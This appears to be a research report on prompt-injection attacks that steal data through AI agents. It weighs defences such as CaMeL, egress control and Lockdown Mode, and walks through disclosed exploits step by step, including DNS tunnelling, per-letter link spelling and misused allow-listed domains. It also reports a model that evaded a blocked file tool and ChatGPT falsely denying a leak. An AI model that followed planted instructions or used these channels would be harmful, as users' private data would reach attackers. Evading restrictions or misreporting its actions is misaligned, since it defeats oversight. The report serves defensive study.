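Developers can try to make the model less likely to obey planted text by training it, marking untrusted text in the prompt, or screening that text with a classifier. They can also limit what the agent can do if it obeys, by restricting where it sends data, what it can access, and when it may act without asking the user. These limits still apply even when an attacker has fooled the model, but they also stop the agent from doing some legitimate work.

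### Making the model less likely to obey

The simplest defence is to tell the model what to ignore. Lan and colleagues tried this on their small agent, which contacted the attacker's server in all 30 runs without a defence. A standing instruction to treat web content as data cut the rate to 67%. Wrapping the page in tags that marked it as untrusted had no effect on its own, but using both together lowered it to 57%.

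The wording of such an instruction matters a great deal. In Rahman and Kim's tests, telling GPT-4o to keep the session token secret made little difference. But a longer instruction, which listed forbidden behaviours and banned sending the token "in any form", cut leaks from 32% of reworded attacks to 0 of 120. Without the words "in any form", the leak rate was 49%.

Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers had trained to ignore instructions in a separate channel for untrusted text. It resisted a standard planted command in all 20 trials, while the ordinary model obeyed every time. Against the reworded attacks, however, SecAlign leaked the token in 32.5% of trials, compared with 21.2% for the ordinary model with no defence. That difference could be due to chance. SecAlign's training covered text tasks but not tool use, so its protection apparently did not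 carry over to tool use.

Large developers train against far more varied attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model of the same name that learned by playing against defending models. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks, and the GPT-5.6 Sol version failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

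That figure covers direct injections, which come from the user and not from web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in content the agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, about 75 times as often as direct injections. The Luna version did slightly better, at 2.94%. But *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Gray Swan test in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna and 20.0% against Sol. Evidently, a model's score on one set of attacks does not reliably predict its score on another.

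A classifier can also screen each page before the agent reads it. Rahman and Kim's classifier flagged all 80 poisoned pages and no clean ones, but they had told it exactly what kind of attack to look for. However, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that detecting them is therefore as hard for such filters as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

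### Attackers who adapt

Testing with only fixed attacks can make a defence, like a model, look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, ten of which were mainly meant to stop prompt injection. They adapted automated attacks to each defence and ran a competition with more than 500 people. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

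| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt according to its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist planted instructions | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
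| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

On fixed attacks, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%.

The automated attackers had advantages that a thief might lack, including plenty of computing power and, against the classifiers, a confidence score after each attempt. But people with limited information also broke every defence they were given. On a subset of the tests, the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of defence because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks.

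Automated attackers have since caught up with human ones. In a replica of an earlier competition, OpenAI found that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Developers who rely only on human testers may therefore miss attacks that a well-funded adversary could find.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 leading models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model resisted every attack.

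### Small failure rates over many pages

A low success rate can still produce a leak if the agent meets enough hostile pages. If each page succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak over n pages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 500 hostile pages independently has a 1% chance of causing a leak, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The expected number of leaks is five.

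An ordinary user is unlikely to face 500 hostile pages. The survey by Khodayari and colleagues found roughly one planted instruction per 100,000 web addresses, and many of those instructions did not seek private data. At that rate, a person would have to read about 50 million pages to meet 500 planted instructions. A service with a million users, whose agents each open 50 pages a day, would meet about 500 every day. A thief can also target someone by email, so the average rate on the web does not limit that person's risk.

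Attempts are also correlated, because a model that resists a trick on one page will probably resist it on the next. In the Gray Swan test, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would have succeeded about 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The gap grows with more attempts. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite a coding test in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt and 63.0% after a hundred. Independent attempts would have raised the latter figure to 99%.

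Correlation changes the chance of at least one leak without changing the expected number of leaks. Suppose all 500 pages use the same trick, which works either on all of them, with a 1% chance, or on none. The chance of any leak is then only 1%, but if the trick works, all 500 pages succeed. This lowers the risk for one person with one bank reference, since a thief gains little from stealing it twice. A provider with millions of customers, however, may see many leaks at once.

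Extra layers of defence can reduce the expected harm even if none is perfect. Anthropic reports that added safeguards cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 in the browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. In the example with 500 pages, a layer that lowered the success rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the expected number of leaks from five to 0.5, and the chance of at least one leak from 99% to 39%. The reductions from several layers multiply only if the layers fail for different reasons, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of classifiers.

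How much risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a leak would do. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts on one assistant failed. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.05% for attackers of similar skill, and more skilled attackers might succeed more often. He accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but would still not deploy an agent where an attack could cause irreversible damage. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

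### Limiting where data can go

Egress control limits where a system may send data. The limit is enforced outside the model, so it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. When Lan and colleagues allowed their agent to contact only a short list of approved domains, the agent still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but every request failed. By comparison, instructions in the prompt had left a leak rate of at least 57%.

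The score was perfect because the attacker's domain in the experiment was not on the list of approved sites. Lan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could use a compromised site on the list, or an approved site that redirects visitors elsewhere. An agent that must browse the open web also cannot work with a short list.

Filters that inspect what the agent sends are less dependable. Lan and colleagues report no leaks with a filter for words such as "password" or with one for random-looking strings. But the agent tried to send the secret in only 23% and 0% of those runs, respectively, and a filter that acts after the model has made its request should not change how often the model tries. It is therefore unclear how much the filters helped prevent leaks.

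Rahman and Kim, whose results are easier to interpret, used the poisoned page to tell the model to disguise the token before sending it. A filter that looked for the exact token reduced leaks only from 57% to 50%. An improved filter that could decode those disguises stopped all the leaks that used them, but missed every leak that used another simple encoding. A list of approved destinations avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on the content being sent.

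Where a fixed list is too strict, the software can ask the user. OpenAI designed a ChatGPT safeguard called Safe Url to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. The software then either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode restricts outside connections more heavily. Confirmation helps only if the user can tell a bad request from a good one, and Lan and colleagues doubt that most people could judge a request described as a connectivity check. People who see many confirmation prompts may also start approving them without reading them.

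Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An assistant summarising a web page, for instance, could not look up the bank reference if it had no mailbox access. Progent, a system from 2025, enforces least privilege with rules about which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, where it cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to fool the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded 2.6% of the time.

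The evidence is encouraging but limited, as the researchers acknowledge. They tried one adaptive attack on one weak model, and the attack's disguise may have made the agent less likely to obey it. They also work for a company that builds defences of this kind. Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

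A harsher test assumes that the attack on the model has already succeeded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the malicious tool call directly, so only the surrounding software could stop it. In a separate comparison, the paper's enforcement layer and Progent both blocked every attack and completed a similar share of tasks.

Simple rules still cannot detect why an agent is using a permitted value. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the example of a contact called Lily. If the user has legitimate reasons to send things to Lily, and an attack also sends something to Lily, a rule that checks only the recipient's name must either allow both or block both. To separate them, the software has to track where the name came from.

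### CaMeL: separating planning from reading

CaMeL records where each piece of data came from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on an earlier proposal by Willison. It has four parts:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program for carrying out the request, and never sees the web pages or emails that the program fetches.
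2. A reading model extracts information from untrusted text, but has no tools. Its answers go into the program's variables, which the planning model cannot see.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches labels to each value, recording its source and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a security policy, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

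Suppose the person with the connected mailbox asks for a summary of the thief's page. The planning model might write this:

```
page = open_page(web_address)
summary = reader("Summarise this page", page)
show_user(summary)
```

The hidden text on the page is an instruction to search the mailbox, but the planning model wrote the program before the software opened the page, and the program contains no such step. The hidden text does reach the reading model, but that model has no tools and has never received the bank's message, so the most it can do is return a bad summary.

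A task that needs both the mailbox and the page is harder to protect. Suppose the person asks the assistant to send their bank reference to the claims address on an insurer's website, and the thief has tampered with the site:

```
mail = search_mail("latest message from my bank")
reference = reader("Find the reference number", mail)
page = open_page(insurer_site)
recipient = reader("Find the claims address", page)
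send_email(to=recipient, body=reference)
```

The planted text can make the reading model return the thief's address. The program then runs as planned but sends the reference to the wrong person. Willison's earlier design had this flaw. CaMeL addresses it by labelling the reference as private mail and the recipient as text from a web page. If the policy allows private mail to go only to trusted recipients, the software asks the user before sending the email. The reference will still go to the thief if the user approves the address without checking it.

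### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

The original evaluation of CaMeL used AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and, in the version used, 629 attack cases. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked every attack of the kind it was designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

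Other researchers have found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, ran adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on the same benchmark:

| System | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% | 53.6% |

*Agent-Sentry*, which also proposes a competing defense, reports a similar result for CaMeL, with 99.3% of attacks blocked and 31.0% of tasks completed. Researchers have little reason to tune a competing defense carefully, but the low completion rate is plausible because CaMeL's planning model must write code for data it has not seen. If it guesses the format of a search result wrongly, the program fails.

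CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on multi-step professional tasks, giving the planning models descriptions of each tool's output. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of these researchers also co-authored CaMeL.

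Some tasks do not fit the design. For example, a person might ask an assistant to read an email and carry out any reasonable requests in it. The planning model cannot plan the steps without seeing the email, but showing it the email would remove the protection. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this trade-off. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

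CaMeL also relies on somebody to write and maintain good policies. It treats everything the user types as a genuine instruction, including hostile text pasted into a request. It doesn't stop a planted instruction that only makes a summary misleading. Its creators also demonstrated side channels, through which data leaks without anyone sending it directly. For example, if a program opens one web page when an account is overdrawn and another when it isn't, the owner of those pages can learn the account's status from which page was opened.

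The protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database of job applicants, an orchestrator summarised the result, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database survived in the summary, which the orchestrator included in its request to the third agent. The third agent's planning model therefore treated the instruction as trusted, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

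The proposed solution sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. These tests used no policies about who may read data, so they measured whether attackers could change the agents' actions, not how well the labels work. The fixed attacks were also fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without a defence.

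As of June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues knew of no standard, independent test of CaMeL and similar systems against adaptive attackers. Clever wording alone should not defeat these systems, because the planning model is never given the planted text. An adaptive attacker would more likely look for mistakes in the policies, a side channel, or a user who approves requests too readily.

### Tracking information more precisely

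Several newer systems are designed to keep CaMeL's protection while completing more tasks. Much of the difficulty comes from labels that spread too far. Once an agent combines a web page with private mail, everything it produces may count as both untrusted and confidential, and strict rules then block ordinary work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion.

One remedy is to judge each input to a tool separately. For instance, an email's recipient must come from a trusted source, but its text can safely quote a public web page. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) tested one such system, PACT, on AgentDojo. On three models, PACT stopped every attack and completed 38–46% of tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security.

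The choice of policy can matter as much as the software that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used one system, FORGE, to compare a policy based on the origin of data with the label-based policy of FIDES, an earlier system. With AgentDojo's own defence also on, the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under the origin-based policy and 33.2% under the FIDES policy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes a different restriction. It lets the reading model use tools and limits that use only after the model has seen untrusted text.

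Labels on variables cannot show what happens inside a model. If a model reads two documents and writes a paragraph, ordinary software cannot tell which document influenced which sentence. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that looks for such influence, including through paraphrases, decisions and notes in long-term memory. In 400 test scenarios, it connected sources to later actions much more reliably than FIDES did. This could help against instructions stored in memory that take effect later, but an estimate of influence cannot provide the guarantee that a strict label does. Side channels also remain a problem. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES does not cover leaks through a program's choice of steps.

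Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are even harder to protect, because the plan depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents, which then used 1.88 times the usual number of tokens. Adding checks by several models raised this to 6.57 times, but an attack that altered the image on the screen still got past the checks.

### Redaction and local models

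Redaction keeps a secret out of the model's context window. Software can replace a bank reference number with a placeholder before the text reaches the model, then restore the number in the answer the user sees. The inference provider never receives the number, so redaction can protect against retention as well as exfiltration.

Software must recognise a secret before it can redact it, and searching for character patterns has the same weaknesses here as in filtering training data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) points out that pattern-based detectors also miss paraphrases and other indirect forms, such as a sentence that describes a number without stating it. Redaction can also remove information that the task requires. For example, an assistant that sees only a placeholder cannot tell the user which digit of a reference number they have mistyped.

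If the software also replaces placeholders with the real data when the agent calls a tool, a hostile page can get the model to put a placeholder in a web address. The software will then insert the real number, and the request will send it to the attacker. The software therefore has to check the destination before it restores anything.

Running the model on the user's own computer keeps the prompt from an inference provider, but the agent's tools can still contact outside servers. Lan and colleagues ran their model locally, and it leaked data in most of their attacks. Four of Rahman and Kim's six models also ran locally, and three of those leaked the token in more than 60% of reworded trials. Models that fit on a personal computer are usually smaller than commercial ones and may be more vulnerable to attacks. Llama 3.1 8B leaked the token in 19.5% of trials with openly worded attacks, which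 never worked on GPT-4o.

With CaMeL, a small model on the user's computer could read the mail and web pages while a stronger model in the cloud writes the program, since reading is generally easier than planning. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the cloud provider would then see the user's request but not the data that the tools return. The provider would still receive the bank reference if the user typed it into the request. A cloud provider could instead run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is hardware meant to hide data from the machine's operator. The agent would still need egress control to stop it from sending the reference to a thief.

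## Attacks found on the open web and in released products

How often an agent encounters planted instructions depends partly on how many web pages contain them. In 2026, three groups published searches of the public web for such instructions. Other researchers have attacked released products and reported the flaws they found to the vendors.

### Searches of the public web

In April 2026, Google described a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages every month. Google first searched for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to check whether each match looked out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the raw matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

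Among the genuine instructions, Google found only "a small number" that aimed to steal data, and the example it gives is a website author's experiment. It saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Google labels only instructions to steal data or destroy files as malicious. Some of the others were pranks that asked an AI to change its tone. Some website owners wanted summaries of their pages to include extra context, while others promoted their own business or tried to drive AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

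Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more instructions in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. That figure is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. It fits a rise from 25 instructions to 33 as well as one from 25,000 to 33,000, and one person experimenting on eight pages could have caused the smaller rise. A larger snapshot could also explain the increase. If the archive had grown from 2 billion pages to 2.64 billion, malicious instructions would be as common as before. Google does not mention correcting for this.

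In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published ten planted instructions that its researchers had found by searching public websites for similar phrases. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, several were fairly innocuous, such as a claim that a page's copyright owner forbids the AI to answer questions about it. Others told an agent to delete files, pay $5,000 through a PayPal link, or hand over a secret API key, which works like a password for software. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes another that steered payments to a donation page.

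At least four of the ten were therefore malicious, but of those the two outlets describe, only the one about the API key sought data. Even that may not have been a real attempt at theft, because it also told the model not to "spit out the flag", and a flag is the hidden answer that players look for in hacking competitions. Neither outlet gives the number of pages searched, so the ten examples illustrate what attackers try but don't show how common such attacks are.

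Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, although neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Shared wording is weak evidence of organisation, because 54 templates account for 95% of the planted instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' survey, and most of those instructions are unrelated to crime.

Their survey is the only one of the three with full counts. They added 3,312 instructions from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to the 12,075 from Common Crawl. They sorted all 15,387 by apparent purpose, sometimes assigning an instruction more than one purpose.

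| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word in your reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do some other task |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
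| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal your hidden instructions |

Nine of the 13 attempted thefts targeted the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The other four targeted other secrets. About one in 1,200 planted instructions was therefore an attempt to steal data, and about one in 3,800 might have targeted something like the bank reference. Even if all 13 came from Common Crawl, the rate would be one per 92 million addresses. At that rate, a service with a million users, each with an agent that opens 50 random pages a day, would encounter one about every two days.

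Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but most of the disruptive instructions are only requests for nonsense, which would spoil a data-collecting program's output without stealing from anyone. Only 157 contained commands, such as to delete files or a database. In the Common Crawl data, website operators had planted 81% of the instructions on their own sites, and 2% came from visitors' comments. The typical author seems to be a website owner who resents AI crawlers.

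The instructions also rarely work. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models obeyed them up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the text kept the markup that shows the page's structure.

All three searches relied on known phrases, so they could miss reworded pretexts like those in Rahman and Kim's experiments. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email, and a hostile site can keep its instructions out of the archive by showing them only to AI agents. The counts are therefore a poor guide to the risk of targeted theft.

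### Theft that starts with an email

Anyone who knew a victim's email address could exploit EchoLeak, one of the best-known product flaws, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail, files and chats. The attacker sent an employee an email with planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the software retrieved that email along with internal documents. The instructions got Copilot to put the most sensitive details available to it into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent them to the attacker when it loaded the image.

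The attack got past several safeguards. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because the researchers had worded it as advice to its human reader. A filter that removed outside links did not recognise a less common way of writing them. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but some approved Microsoft services would fetch an outside address on request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no affected customers.

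ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that gathers material from many sources for a report. If a user had connected Gmail and asked for a report on their mail, hidden text in one message could make the agent collect personal details from the others. The agent then sent those details to the attacker by opening the attacker's web address with the details appended. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers and not from the user's browser, security software on an employer's network could not detect it. The security company Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, OpenAI had fixed it by early August, and Radware disclosed it in September.

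OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, but in January 2026 Radware described a way around this. The planted text supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the matching addresses in order. OpenAI has since fixed that flaw too.

### Links that spell out a secret

Willison, in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, describes how Ayush Paul extracted personal details from Claude's memory in a July 2026 demonstration. Claude's tool for fetching web pages was supposed to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. Ordinary software enforced this rule, so an instruction to append data to an attacker's address would have failed even if the model had followed it.

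But the tool also accepted links in pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website that told visiting AI assistants to authenticate themselves by giving their user's name. The first page had a link for each letter of the alphabet, and the next page had another set. Each link Claude followed sent the server one more letter. A ten-digit bank reference would take ten such steps. The site showed this text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetching tool, so an archive such as Common Crawl would have recorded a harmless page.

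Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. It did not pay Paul a reward because, it said, it had already found the problem internally. In September 2025, Anthropic had listed earlier fetch results in its developer documentation as one of the places from which Claude was allowed to take an address. It also warned in that documentation that some risk of exfiltration remained.

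In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that put users' stored files at risk. The agent needed approval to email other people but not to email its own user. Although these emails went only to the person who already owned the data, they could contain an image from an outside server, and opening the email sent a request to that server. OneDrive, Microsoft's file store, can create download links that work without a login. A planted instruction could make the agent include such a link in the image's address, which would let an attacker who controlled the server download the file. Willison did not mention a fix or any victims.

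### Approved destinations that attackers can use

Lan and colleagues warned that an attacker could misuse a site on an agent's approved list. Willison has collected several product flaws of this kind:

| Product | Approved destination | How the data could leave | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce (September 2025) | A domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered the domain and received sales contacts through image requests | Corrected the list and added a check on links the agent produces |
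| Google Antigravity (November 2025) | A public service that logs web requests | The agent's browser sent code and cloud passwords to the attacker's log | Listed data theft as a known issue that it was working on |
| Superhuman (January 2026) | Google Docs | An image address submitted the contents of emails to the attacker's Google form | Issued a fix |
| Claude Cowork (January 2026) | Anthropic's own service for developers | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's Anthropic account | None mentioned |

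In three of these cases, the approved site was working normally. Anyone can create a Google form or open an Anthropic account and read the data sent to it. A rule that checks only the domain does not distinguish the user's account from the attacker's. A safe list of approved sites would have to exclude every service on which a stranger can collect data, which would rule out much of the useful web.

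The Antigravity case also shows that a model can get around a restriction that covers only some of its tools. Antigravity's default settings blocked its file-reading tools from opening the file that held the passwords. When those tools failed, Gemini, the model that runs the agent, printed the file with a general-purpose command.

### Hidden channels out of ChatGPT's code environment

ChatGPT can write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs the code in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI cut off from direct internet access. The security company Check Point has reported two ways for data to leave the container.

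Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a channel through DNS, the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. ChatGPT's container could not open a website, but it could still look up its address. A lookup passes from server to server until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data placed in the first part of a name under that domain. Long texts need many lookups, and the attacker's server reassembles the pieces. Replies can carry commands back into the container.

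To demonstrate the theft, the researchers built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with added instructions, that acted as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. The attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT confidently denied it. According to Check Point, the model operated as if the container could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer requiring the user's consent.

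The attack would also have worked without a custom GPT, if a user had copied a malicious prompt from a website that promised better answers or free premium features. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

The other channel, which Check Point disclosed in September 2026, never left OpenAI's systems. Containers sometimes need extra software packages, and OpenAI supplied these through an internal store that served many customers. As Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, explains, a container could also attach notes to the packages in this store, and containers belonging to other accounts could read them. An attack worked like this:

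1. The attacker, using an ordinary ChatGPT account, left a command in a note on one of the packages.
2. The victim opened a shared conversation or custom GPT in which the attacker had hidden instructions, and asked an unrelated question.
3. The instructions got ChatGPT to fetch the command from the store while it was working on the question.
4. ChatGPT searched the victim's connected Gmail account and wrote the result in another note.
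5. The attacker's container read that note.

The victim got a normal answer, and the only sign of the theft was a label, "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail. The demonstration used Gmail, but any connected service could have been at risk, as could uploaded files and earlier chats. A filter on traffic between OpenAI and the internet would not have helped, because the data travelled between two of OpenAI's own containers.

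OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the store. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point warned that other AI platforms may have the same design. The store may also have played a part in a real break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's August investigation. Medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that Check Point says it had demonstrated the weakness before the attack, and that both cases trace back to the same internal service.

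### Lockdown Mode and its bypass

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, closes many data-leakage channels in advance, whereas most fixes close one channel after somebody has found it. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends it for people who face a high risk of attack, such as executives and security teams, and states that most users don't need it. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June.

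With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads web pages only from stored copies, so browsing sends no live requests out of OpenAI's network. Answers can't display images from the web, and ChatGPT can't download files. Deep Research is unavailable, as is Agent Mode, which lets ChatGPT carry out tasks on websites. The setting also restricts live connections to other apps, although a company's administrators can allow particular apps and actions within them.

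In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT may still follow a thief's hidden text in a stored page, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page warns that such text can affect the accuracy of an answer. But ChatGPT can no longer open the thief's web address, so it should be unable to send the bank reference there. The setting protects only against exfiltration. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*, it doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models.

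The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's warning that Lockdown Mode may leave some risk from enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features, or new techniques. Check Point found a way to get data out through a feature that few people would associate with data theft.

ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page whose code appears in a conversation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that the preview runs in a sandbox, a restricted area that can't read ChatGPT's stored login data and needs the user's consent to contact other sites. ChatGPT intercepted the previewed page's direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's settings permitted pop-up windows and exempted them from its restrictions. The page could create a second frame inside itself, which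 had a fresh copy of the window-opening function that ChatGPT didn't intercept. A window opened through that copy could send chat messages to the attacker.

Lockdown Mode restricted the tools that the model could call, but this request came from the application that displayed the model's output. The attacker still had to get the code into a conversation through a malicious prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat. Loupia (2026) reports in *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* that the theft then needed no click from the victim in ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop application. The attacker could also use the pop-up to show a fake update and trick the victim into installing malware.

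OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026, and TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that it did so on its servers. Check Point's findings became public in early November, about a week after another company, Parameter Labs, described an unrelated flaw in the same preview feature that also exposed users' conversations. If someone opened a shared ChatGPT link and clicked the preview once, the attacker's code ran with that person's login and could take over their account.

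### Closing one channel at a time

In these cases, the vendor usually removed the channel without claiming to have made the model immune to planted instructions. Once Anthropic's tool stopped following links from fetched pages, Paul's method failed no matter how persuasive the website was.

A product can have many external channels, and developers keep adding features that create more. OpenAI closed at least five in ChatGPT between August 2025 and September 2026: the addresses that Deep Research built, the ready-made addresses, the DNS lookups, the package store and the pop-up windows. Three of them relied on parts of the product built mainly for purposes other than communicating with outsiders. Someone checking an assistant for Willison's three conditions could easily have overlooked those three and concluded that it had no external channel.

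Broader fixes make the product less useful. Lockdown Mode disables most of ChatGPT's research and agent features, and Anthropic's fix prevents Claude's fetching tool from browsing from page to page. They still seem better for someone who handles very sensitive data. Lockdown Mode had one known hole, which could be exploited only with a flaw in the browser sandbox, while an ordinary account was exposed to every channel its features offered.

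### Published flaws and unknown victims

The published cases are a biased sample. Researchers publish attacks that work and rarely mention the products they failed to break. They also concentrate on popular products, so ChatGPT's long list of flaws doesn't show that it is less secure than less-tested rivals. Aim Security, Radware, Check Point and Forcepoint all sell security products or services, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Fixes by the makers of the affected products are good evidence that the flaws were real, but most of the reports describe a successful demonstration and don't include how often the attack failed.

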